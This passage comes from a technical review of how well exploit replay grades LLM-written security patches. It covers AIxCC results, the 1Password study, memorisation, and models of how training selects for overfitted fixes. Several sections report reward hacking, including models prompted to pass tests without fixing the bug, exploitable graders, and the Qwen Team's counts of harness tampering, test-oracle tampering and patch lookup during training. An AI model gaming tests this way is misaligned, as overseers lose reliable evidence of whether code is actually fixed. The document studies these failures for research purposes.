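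The rarest pattern is a check so broad that it rejects valid input. It is rare because agents usually make their checks too narrow. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints, and it used to crash on `range(9.9, [])` because it treated the empty array as a string. A patch can stop the crash by raising an error at that point unless both endpoints are strings. This patch passes PHP's existing tests, but it rejects a number paired with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP deliberately accepts.

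### Expert review after the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, offers evidence from a less selective set of tasks. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for and patching vulnerabilities without human help. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers had written most of these vulnerabilities by hand so that no model could have seen the fixes in training.

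*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's scoring. A PoC earned one or two points and a patch earned three to six, depending on how early the team submitted it. A patch had to remove the vulnerability and preserve the program's functions. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for patching a vulnerability only if it had also found a PoC for it. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's PoCs, so a patch that blocked its own team's PoC could still fail against a rival's.

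The rules also reduced a team's score on a challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong, but only by 6% when half were wrong and 13% when six in ten were. A team unsure of a patch therefore had good reason to submit it anyway.

To find out how hard the vulnerabilities were, Zhang and colleagues ran two reference agents on them, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. MultiRetrieval is a simple loop from the winning team's system that searches the code and writes patches. Both agents had the PoC, the sanitizer report and the crash stack. Two experts then judged whether the patches that met the usual three conditions were semantically correct.

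The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). That left Claude Code with correct fixes for 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval with 31. MultiRetrieval had more passing patches but fewer correct fixes, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of iterations, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for a Java archive extractor, was meant to prevent the kind of escape seen in plexus-utils, but it also rewrote relative symbolic links as absolute paths when it should only have checked where they led.

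The experts and the tests judged patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that the researchers chose because its training predated the competition. Newer models do better on the same vulnerabilities, according to *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, a later study by the winning team, Team Atlanta, that *PatchBench* cites. The study accepted patches under the same three conditions and gave each agent up to three attempts, with the error output after each failure. A high pass rate in that study therefore doesn't measure what share of the accepted patches were wrong.

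The teams' own systems mostly had lower error rates than the reference agents. Of the patches that counted in the final, 83.8% from Team Atlanta were correct, as were 79.2% from Trail of Bits (the security firm that built Buttercup) and all 11 from the team Shellphish. Zhang and colleagues point out that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticise the patch. Team Atlanta tried every PoC it had before submitting a patch, and Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes.

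This supports the case for wider testing but is far from proving it. RoboDuck also ran its patches against every PoC it had, yet only 31.7% of its 63 patches were correct, largely because it submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish's perfect record comes from few patches and may partly reflect which vulnerabilities it attempted. The comparison with the reference agents is also rough, because the teams' rates come from the competition's records and the agents' 38% to 46% comes from a separate expert review.

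The final also produced some evidence that models can fix vulnerabilities beyond those shown by the exploits they have, although exploit replay gives no credit for this. Five of the vulnerabilities were buffer overflows of the same type at different places in one parser in the network tool shadowsocks. Three teams fixed some for which they had no PoC, because their systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together.

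### Three generations of models

Le and colleagues studied 112 security-relevant bugs (62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. Every bug has a PoC and at least one test that the maintainers added with their own fix. When they compared models, they gave the agent a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

| Model | Stops the PoC (%) | Passes the existing tests (%) | Passes the developer's tests (%) | Stops the PoC but fails the developer's tests |
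|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 38 of 87 patches (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 41 of 95 patches (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 33 of 101 patches (33%) |

Over the whole period in the table, scores rose more on the developer's tests (16.9 points) than on the PoC (12.5), and the wrong share fell from 44% to 33%. This doesn't fit Le and colleagues' conclusion that newer models have become better at suppressing symptoms but only marginally better at satisfying developers. The first step does fit it, with a gain of 7.1 points on the PoC and 4.4 on the developer's tests, but in the second step Opus 4.7 gained 5.4 points on the PoC and 12.5 on the developer's tests. A better explanation is that replay scores are close to their ceiling and no longer reflect most of the progress, much as they barely separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.6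 Sol.

A third is still a high share of wrong patches for agents that had never seen the PoC. Giving the model the same PoC that is later used to test its patch is therefore not the only reason replay accepts bad patches. A single input is a small sample of *V*, even when the model can't tailor its patch to that input. The existing tests did little to filter out bad patches, since nearly all patches from all three models passed them.

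A patch can fail a developer's test and still be secure. The over-strict PHP patch fixes the vulnerability but fails because it breaks a feature, and other patches may fail because the model chose a reasonable behaviour that differs from the maintainers' choice. The bugs also come from projects whose maintainers are careful enough to add a test with each fix. The figures of 33% to 44% therefore measure disagreement with maintainers, and the share of patches that leave users exposed is probably smaller.

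### What the agent receives before it starts

The same agent can get very different replay scores on the same bugs, depending on what it is given. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 with and without the scripts for building and testing each project. On the C and C++ bugs, the scripts raised the share of patches that stopped the PoC from 72% to 92%. They made almost no difference in Go, where nearly every project builds with the same command. Each C project tends to have its own build process, so a replay score in C partly measures whether the agent could get the program to compile.

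The effect of giving the agent the PoC also depended on the PoC's form. In C and C++, it was usually a file of opaque bytes, and giving it to the agent changed nothing, perhaps because the agent already had a sanitizer report that located the crash. In Go, the PoC was a short program that shows which function to call and how. When the agent was given that program, 59 of 62 patches stopped the PoC, up from 43, and 30 passed the developer's tests, up from 26.

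Only about four of the 16 extra passes were fixes that the maintainers' tests would accept, and the share of passing fixes that were wrong rose from about 40% to 49%. These results come from single runs on a few dozen bugs, but they fit the oracle-reuse problem that Iranmanesh and colleagues described, in which an agent that can see the exploit improves faster at blocking it than at repairing the bug.

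Technical faults can also lower a score. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code was spending many minutes on commands that should have taken a second. Before each command, it called a smaller model to check that the command was safe. Their set-up did not connect it to that model, so every call hung for about 120 seconds. An agent that runs out of time this way looks as if it couldn't fix the bug. The delay affects large projects most because they need the most commands.

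### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published much lower figures in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They chose six serious vulnerabilities whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain full control of it. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

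Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 made 6,480 attempts between them, with prompts that varied in style and accuracy. The researchers set aside 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch. The company's summary, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered.
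- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly altered the program's behaviour.
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

The clean rate was 31% when the prompt contained only vetted information and 15% when it misstated the cause or the remedy. News reports blurred these categories. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a full success rate of 47%, which is close to the sum of the first two groups and well above the clean rate. The article did note that neither model was the newest available.

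Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the review found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or barred them from testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. The review also found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

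The complaint about the prompts is fair, so 26% is a poor estimate of what a well-equipped agent can do. The 31% for vetted information doesn't settle the matter, because accurate information doesn't make up for not being allowed to test. But the 86% doesn't refute the 26%, because it is a replay score. The two sides counted different sets of patches, so the figures don't give the exact share of patches that were wrong, but we would expect a gap that wide if many patches blocked the exploit and left the flaw in place.

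1Password describes such patches for Spring AI, a Java framework in which user input could reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input before it reached the component. That blocks the known attack string, but the component will still execute any expression that gets past the filter. The proper fix is to replace the component with a restricted version. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as full fixes were fragile in this way.

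Doubts about the grading are more serious. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each judging its own work and the other's, and people reviewed the disagreements. The reported rates are averages of the models' grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, says that by the paper's own account, the graders missed most of the defects they were supposed to catch. If so, the true clean rate may be even lower than 26%. That would not support calling the study too pessimistic, but it would make the figures unreliable. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also criticizes the study for arithmetic errors and neglect of earlier research.

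When 1Password updated its summary in October, it acknowledged that the study's constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and it named stronger verification as the next thing to study. It has also released all 6,480 patches, so others can regrade them. Until someone does, the study is better evidence of how patches for complicated flaws go wrong than of how often they do.

### Fixes the model may have remembered

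An agent can also earn a high replay score with patches that work but are not its own, like Codex's guard in OpenEXR. Most benchmarks use old vulnerabilities whose fixes have been public for years. The *PatchBench* team devised a measure called DiffBLEU to estimate how often agents reproduce them. It compares the agent's patch Δa with the developers' patch Δd, and also the surrounding code Ca and Cd:

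DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(Δd, Δa) + 0.3 · BLEUw(Δd, Δa) + 0.2 · AST(Cd, Ca) + 0.2 · DF(Cd, Ca)

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. BLEUw does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. AST compares the grammatical structure of the code, and DF compares how values pass from one variable to another. Before counting, the method strips out comments, replaces literal text with placeholders and keeps added lines separate from removed ones, so that changing an error message doesn't hide a copied check.

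The researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. They set that threshold using 100 patches that three people had labelled as similar or not similar to the developers' fix. On another 100 patches, the threshold produced no false positives and missed very few similar patches.

On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the agents' patches exceeded the threshold: 22.0% for Codex, 24.3% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 27.7% for Claude Code. The same three models copied less, averaging 11%, when they worked without an agent's tools and saw only the code around the flaw. The researchers suggest that the wider context an agent collects helps the model recall the fix.

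Other explanations are possible. If a missing bounds check has one natural form, an agent that understands the bug will write the same fix the developers did. Agents probably understand more bugs than models without tools do. The agents may also have found some fixes rather than remembered them. Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench supplies each project with its full version history, where a simple search can find the later fix.

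This happened in their own experiment with bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier issue by number. Claude Code searched the history for that number, found the maintainers' fix and applied the same change, as a human developer would have done.

*PatchBench* rewrites its tasks so that copying doesn't help. The researchers move each vulnerability to a newer version of its project, and they rename variables, reorder code and restructure conditions around the flaw. With these changes, the share of patches above the threshold drops to 0.0% for Codex, 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini and 1.4% for Claude Code.

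Some of that drop has causes other than the rewriting. The vulnerabilities in the *PatchBench* tasks are also harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the reference patch, which gives a similarity of zero regardless of what the model has memorized. A fair test would run the same agents on the same vulnerabilities before and after the rewriting.

The historical fix also does not always remove the vulnerability. One commit that ARVO lists as the fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was decoded, so the old PoC no longer triggered the overflow, which was still there. The commit nevertheless passes the usual check on a benchmark's reference fixes, which requires the PoC to work before the fix and fail after it.

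### Uses that remain

A failed replay is much more informative than a pass. Across all the controlled experiments by Le and colleagues, only one of 734 outcomes was a patch that failed to stop the PoC but passed the developer's tests. Replay can therefore reject patches with little risk of losing good ones, if the grader runs the PoC properly. For the same reason, a replay score is an approximate upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities repaired. An agent that stops 60% of the PoCs has repaired at most about 60% of the vulnerabilities.

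Replay can also separate weak agents from strong ones when scores are well below the maximum. On *PatchBench*, the three agents that stopped the most PoCs also solved the most tasks, and the two that stopped the fewest solved the fewest. The two rankings differed in the middle of the table and among agents above 95%. A developer who keeps the tasks, prompt and tools fixed can also use a sudden fall in the score to detect that something may have broken.

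Converting the score into a repair rate requires an estimate of *w* for the specific agent and kind of vulnerability, because *w* varies with both. On *PatchBench* alone, it ranged from 36% to 56%. Experts can estimate it by judging a random sample of the patches that passed. This is slow: reviewers in the AIxCC study needed a person-week for each reference agent, whereas generating Claude Code's patches cost about $120. Experts don't need to review patches that fail replay, since those don't stop even the known attack.

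## Whether training on exploit replay selects for overfitted fixes

A wrong patch that passes does more than inflate a score once a model trains on it. Le and colleagues warn that each undeserved pass becomes an example that teaches the model to write similar superficial patches. They don't measure this effect, but the argument for it is easy to set out:

1. Exploit replay accepts overfitted fixes.
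2. Models write such fixes often.
3. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.
4. Nothing in the reward favours a correct fix over an overfitted one.

The 2016 check in plexus-utils showed that the first premise is true. The second holds at least for hard vulnerabilities, since about 45% of the patches that stopped the PoC on PatchBench were wrong. The third describes the purpose of training, and the fourth holds for any reward that gives 1 for every pass and 0 for every failure.

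If all four premises hold, a trained model will write more overfitted fixes, but it will also write more correct ones. The premises don't determine which kind will increase faster.

### A small model of the selection

Suppose a model writes a correct patch with probability *c*, an overfitted patch that passes replay with probability *o*, and a failing patch with probability *f*, where *c* + *o* + *f* = 1. The wrong share among accepted patches is then

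*o* / (*c* + *o*)

Rejection sampling on exploit replay trains the student on the teacher's patches that block the exploit, both correct and overfitted. If 30% of the teacher's attempts are correct, 20% are overfitted and 50% fail, then 40% of the student's examples are overfitted. A student that reproduced this mixture perfectly would write correct patches 60% of the time and overfitted ones 40% of the time. Both rates and the replay score would be double the teacher's, but the overfitted share of passing patches would still be 40%.

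Reinforcement learning gets to the same place gradually, at least in an idealised version where each kind of patch grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Passes earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average is *c* + *o*, and

d*c*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *c* − *o*) = *cf*

d*o*/d*t* = *o*(1 − *c* − *o*) = *of*

Correct and overfitted patches grow at the same relative rate, *f*, until no failures remain. The ratio *o*/*c* never changes.

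The best agent on PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, has *c* = 0.592 and *o* = 0.380, so training with equal rewards would end with 60.9% correct and 39.1% overfitted patches. The PatchBench team chose tasks where the bug's cause is hard to locate, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that such an agent has little left to learn from replay. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training on groups of 16 attempts at each task, with a sampler that drops every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, because comparing them gives no signal. If each attempt passed independently with probability *c* + *o* = 0.972, about 63% of the groups would contain only passes and so be dropped.

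In practice, the two kinds of passing patch rarely earn exactly the same. Tracing a malformed value back to its source usually takes longer than adding a guard where the program crashed, and an agent on a limited budget may run out before it finishes. Say that this costs correct fixes a fraction *k* of their expected reward, while an additional test catches a fraction *d* of overfitted fixes. The expected rewards are now 1 − *k* and 1 − *d*. The average reward affects both kinds equally and cancels out, which leaves

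d/d*t* ln(*o*/*c*) = *k* − *d*

If *k* is larger than *d*, overfitted fixes gradually displace correct ones. With the PatchBench figures as starting values, the share of wrong fixes would reach 56% once *o*/*c* had doubled. If *d* is larger, *o*/*c* falls.

Nobody has measured *k* for vulnerability repair, and its sign probably depends on the task. Training can raise *k* when the reward favours short work. In *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, the grader compares passing solutions and favours those that use fewer tokens, though it also compares their quality, which has the opposite effect. Running out of money explains little of Codex's overfitting on PatchBench, however, because a budget five times as large barely helped.

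For small bugs, *k* may well be negative, because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, so a reward for brevity favours the correct patch. This probably explains why a model told to cheat so often returned the reference patch in Rajan's audit, although Rajan acknowledges that the model may have memorised some of these fixes. When the prompt showed part of the reference patch as a fix to avoid, only 6 of 141 passing patches matched it.

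The effect of *d* also depends on which overfitted fixes the test catches. A fixed test gives the same result each time it runs on a given patch, so training against it eliminates only the kinds of overfitted fix it detects. If a test always caught half of Codex's overfitted fixes and never caught the others, training would bring the wrong share to 24%, not zero.

Two of the model's simplifications leave out ways the wrong share can rise even when rewards are equal. One is the idealised learning rule. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, with one adjustable score for each kind of patch, an update strengthens each kind in proportion to both its reward and how common it already is. The ratio *o*/*c* then grows on any task where overfitted patches outnumber correct ones and shrinks where they are rarer.

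The other is that the model treats all tasks alike. Take an easy task on which 90% of patches are correct and 10% overfitted, and a hard one on which 2% are correct, 18% overfitted and 80% failing. At the start, 23% of all passing patches are wrong. Training under the idealised rule turns the hard task's failures into passes without changing *o*/*c* on either task, so it doesn't select for overfitting within a task. But the hard task now supplies half of all passes, and 90% of those are wrong, which raises the overall wrong share to 50%.

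### Wrong fixes in released training data

The best evidence on how often tests reward wrong patches comes from ordinary bug fixes in Python. Rajan first had a model try to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. The model received the bug report, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix to avoid, and proposed up to three patches. Another model then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a patch that passed the tests gave a different result from the reference patch on any of these inputs.

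With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, were hackable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs, or 32.0% when the prompt left out the reference patch. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the attacker and the tests. It also overstates the number of wrong patches, because a different result isn't always wrong. On 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input that the bug report itself describes, which is stronger evidence of a wrong fix.

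Careful benchmark maintenance doesn't remove the problem. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks, Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. One of its patches implements a security option for untrusted arguments by rejecting only the two arguments that appear in the tests.

These attacks show what a model can get past the tests when it is told to cheat. To find out what training has rewarded, Rajan examined three public collections of agent runs, in which every run had passed its tests. SWE-smith plants bugs in Python projects, so its reference patches reverse those bugs. R2E-Gym uses real commits, and NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces also covers real projects.

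| Collection | Patches compared by execution | Different on an input from the bug report | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not reported | 9 (2.3%) |

The wrong patches include one that leaves the access-token endpoint without its HTTPS check and one that leaves a registry of syntax highlighters loading only 400 of its 589 entries. In two of the Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests cover only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignores the bug report earns the full reward.

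AI models made every judgment in the last column, with no human labels. On SWE-smith, a second reviewing model agreed with 56 of the 60 verdicts that a patch was wrong and called another 32 patches wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The 873 patches exclude any with the same text as the reference, so the rate for the whole collection is a little lower. But a script with a dozen inputs will miss some errors, which may make the measured rate too low.

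All of these rates are far below the 39% from PatchBench. PatchBench's standard explains part of the gap, since it fails a patch for behaving differently from its reference, and 60.7% of the SWE-smith patches behaved differently from theirs on some input. The bugs behind these rates are also easier. But ordinary tests also have an advantage over exploit replay, because they specify what the program should return. A patch that deletes a feature or returns early will usually fail such a test, but it can easily block a PoC. We should therefore expect *o* to be larger under replay than in Rajan's figures, though we can't work out from those figures how much larger.

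Even for ordinary code, estimates differ widely on how often capable models, unprompted, submit wrong patches that pass the tests. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the benchmark DeepSWE and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The TestJack audit by Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but their rules for calling a patch wrong must account for much of the difference. Rajan required a difference that showed up when the code was run and that concerned a requirement in the instructions, followed by three separate model verdicts, and describes the count as a lower bound. TestJack requires only one new test that the reference passes and the patch fails. The second premise is therefore well supported for hard vulnerabilities but unsettled for everyday bugs.

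### Training against weak tests

SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on the SWE-smith runs, but nobody has trained a comparison model on the same runs without the wrong patches, so the audit can't show how those patches affected the model. Rajan makes no claim about their effect. One agent trained with reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym solved 43% of the tasks that an early version of the audit had flagged and 29% of the others, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53).

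Zhang (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the exercises, rewarding it in one condition for passing the original tests and in the other for passing the added ones. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps in each, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

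On exercises held back from training, the models trained on the added tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74 points, which rules out a loss of 1.5 points, the smallest that Zhang had decided beforehand would matter. Training on the weak tests barely reduced ability, although those tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training.

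Zhang's more detailed measurements match the small model well. A false pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones. Under the weak tests, false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Doubling the length of training did not increase their share either. Zhang's explanation, which also follows from the equations, is that a correct program and a false pass in the same group earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish them. Training selected errors the model was already making rather than teaching it new ones, since the same wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the untrained model, at similar or higher rates for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors.

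Weak tests did push training towards wrong code on some exercises. The training method scores each attempt against a group of others at the same exercise. In about 12% of the groups that contained any pass, every pass was false, so training reinforced only programs that failed the added tests. These groups were concentrated in exercises that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, by sampling the untrained model. False passes made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on those exercises and 2.1% on the rest.

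This result offers limited reassurance about vulnerability repair because training changed the models little. Scores on the held-out exercises rose by less than three points in either condition. When training converts few failures into passes, it has little chance to change the wrong share, and the effect in the two-task example above could not have appeared. The audit also found that about half of the false passes weren't really wrong and traced them to causes such as faulty added tests. On held-out exercises with leaky tests, the models trained on the added tests finished 1.60 points ahead, but Zhang looked for this difference only after seeing the data, five exercises account for most of it, and it did not replicate cleanly in two other model families. Zhang limits the paper's claims to small models and short training.

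Errors in weak tests may also do more harm than their rate suggests. Studies of noisy rewards usually flip verdicts at random, and Zhang cites one in which up to 15% of such noise did little harm to training. Random errors average out over many attempts, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang also describes an arithmetic experiment in which systematic false passes led to results ranging from a lower plateau to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. A PoC that misses the sibling directory in plexus-utils makes this kind of systematic error because it will miss the directory on every attempt.

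Teaching a model to cheat deliberately seems to be harder than rewarding its mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, some of which a submission could beat just by including a particular comment. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless they prompted the models to do it. Many of the apparent hacks were buggy attempts at real solutions that passed incomplete tests.

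The researchers then switched to fine-tuning, training models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit. On 13 new kinds, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25% and Qwen used fewer than 5%. One model's resistance to learning to hack is therefore weak evidence that another will resist. In rejection sampling too, a few hundred gamed fixes among the student's examples might be enough to teach one model family to hack but not another.

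Larger training runs give more cause for concern. *The Verification Horizon* describes reinforcement learning by the Qwen Team in which an unmonitored model's pass rate stayed high late in training, while its rate of passing without suspicious shortcuts fell sharply. Those shortcuts mostly involved finding the published fix, so the model was gaming the tests more often rather than writing more overfitted patches. Rajan and Zhang both cite research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Zhang notes that this effect seems to come from cheating, which ordinary wrong passes don't involve. An honest but incomplete patch like the 2016 check doesn't involve it either.

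### Tests the model has seen and tests it hasn't

The Qwen Team also counted how often each behaviour in its classification occurred during training runs and how often runs containing it passed. The overall pass rate was 59.99%.

| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) | Pass rate of those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Repository-history mining | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.78 | 56.39 |
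| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| External fix lookup | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.32 | 72.34 |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69 | 47.29 |

Overfitting to visible tests was the most common behaviour, and it was associated with a pass rate more than eight points below average. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence against the worry that training selects for overfitted fixes, since a behaviour that earns less reward than average should become rarer. The association may partly run the other way, because an agent stuck on a difficult bug has more reason to rely on whatever tests it can find. Still, the low pass rate makes sense given how the reward was determined. The Qwen Team's pipeline builds each task from a developer's change, splits off the tests in that change and uses them for grading. An agent that fits its code to the tests already in the repository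 may therefore miss requirements that only the grading tests check.

In exploit replay, the visible test is usually also the grader, so code that passes one passes the other. A line that rejects `../escape.txt` would earn full reward, whereas it would probably have failed under the Qwen Team's arrangement. The behaviour with the low pass rate in the table could therefore have one of the highest pass rates under replay.

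*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a visible test can misdirect repair. In its system, one model writes a test from the bug report, and another repairs the code, rerunning that test after each attempt without being able to change it. Work ends when the test passes, much as it ends when the PoC is blocked in the usual loop for vulnerability repair. Hidden tests then determine whether the bug is fixed. With no generated test, the repairing model solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Using tests from an untrained model of the same kind lowered its score to 57.3%, while using tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%.

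Tao and colleagues also trained the repairing model, with a reward that used the hidden tests as well as the visible one. After training, the model solved 68.3% without any generated test. The gain appeared on tests the model had never run, which is the result one would want after training on vulnerabilities.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) goes further and keeps all the tests for the bug out of the agent's copy of the project. Grading applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy and computes

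*s* = (targets gained / targets) − (guarded tests broken / guarded tests) + *β* · [all targets gained and nothing broken]

The targets are tests that the fix must make pass, and the guarded tests are those that already passed. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent can't read these tests or interfere with them. For vulnerabilities, the targets could be exploits that the model had never run, such as an archive entry that leads to the sibling directory.

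In the small model, hiding a test lowers *o* at the outset because patches that detect the test lose their advantage. It also raises *d* to the extent that the hidden inputs differ from the visible one. Hiding the only PoC lowers *o* without raising *d*, which fits the many wrong patches that Le and colleagues saw even from models without the PoC.

### How repair models have been rewarded so far

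No published reinforcement learning run appears to have rewarded a model's security patches by replaying an exploit. Most of the work has used rewards that don't involve executing the code. Among the systems in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, which covers papers up to December 2025, PairCode and SecRepair reward similarity to the reference patch, comparing both the code itself and a language model's representation of its meaning. A third, Vul-R2, uses a learned model to judge the repair.

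Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, explain why they did without execution. The large collections of real vulnerabilities mostly lack the build environments and test cases it requires. They also rejected language models as judges, because earlier work had found that even strong models often fail to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Their reward is the average of four similarities between the generated patch and the human one:

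*R* = (BLEU + AST + DFG + CFG) / 4

The first three measure text, grammatical structure and the flow of values, much as in DiffBLEU. CFG compares the order in which statements can run. A patch that fails to parse gets no credit.

The purpose was to stop models from copying surface patterns. Yang and colleagues had found that models trained by imitation failed on 40% to 70% of cases when only the variable names changed. In one example, a model correctly guarded against a read past the end of a buffer, but produced an irrelevant patch when `plenbytes` was renamed `nbytes`. Their trained model improved on earlier systems by about a third on CodeBLEU, but that measure combines much the same components as the reward. Human evaluators, whose ratings are more independent evidence, rated the model on a par with GPT-4o.

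A similarity reward makes different mistakes from exploit replay. It gives little credit to a sound fix in an unexpected form, and it would score the two checks in plexus-utils almost the same, because the most important difference between them is a single added separator. It does penalise wholesale deletion and crude guards, which replay accepts, because neither closely resembles the developers' patch. But if that patch has gaps, the reward favours fixes with the same gaps.

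Several systems come close to using exploits as a reward for repair. *MiMo-V2.6* rewards a model for reproducing a known crash rather than fixing it. Its training draws on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, which has tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and each training environment includes the full source and a compiled program. Much of what Yang and colleagues lacked therefore exists now, and a developer could turn such a collection into repair tasks by adding the existing tests and rewarding the model when the crash no longer occurs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's system for AIxCC, used reinforcement learning to train a model that finds relevant code for a separate model, which writes the patch. Part of the reward depended on whether the patched code was sound, but the model that wrote the patch was not the one being trained.

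The most closely related method, from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), trains a model to write new code securely. The security part of the reward is 0 if any of a fixed set of attacks produces a violation and 1 otherwise, and a separate part rewards working features. An attacking model writes the attacks once, after reading solutions from the untrained model, because writing new ones at every step would cost too much. The attacks therefore target mistakes the model made before training. If the model starts writing code differently and makes new mistakes, the attacks may miss them, and the security reward will still be 1. It therefore matters that the final evaluation uses the benchmark's own safety tests, which play no part in any reward.

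Lbath and colleagues have already used exploit replay as a filter in rejection sampling. SEC-bench also scores patches by replay, so their student's gain of 14.7 points there could consist of correct fixes, overfitted ones or a mixture. If the same share of passing patches was wrong before and after training, as the small model predicts for a uniform set of tasks, most of the gain comes from correct fixes as long as that share is below one half. If the new passes came mainly from tasks where the student could block the exploit but not repair the vulnerability, most of the gain comes from overfitted fixes. Running developers' tests or fresh exploits on the student's patches from before and after training would distinguish these cases.

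## Testing with exploit variants, developers' tests and output comparison

Besides running the single PoC, a grader can run other exploits for the same vulnerability, run the tests the maintainers wrote for their own fix, or compare the patched program's output with that of a program known to be fixed. Each method takes work to set up, but the grader can then reuse the same inputs for every patch to that vulnerability, which keeps the effort manageable even in training. Each also relies on a fix someone has already written, and this reliance causes most of the errors.

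### Exploit variants from fuzzing

Ordinary fuzzers are poor at finding exploit variants because they favour inputs that reach new code, which spreads their search over the whole program. A directed fuzzer stays near one place in the code. *PatchBench* uses one called ConcFuzz, which generates inputs that follow the PoC's path through the program up to some branch and then diverge. Some of these inputs still crash the program by a slightly different route, while others run much of the same code without crashing.

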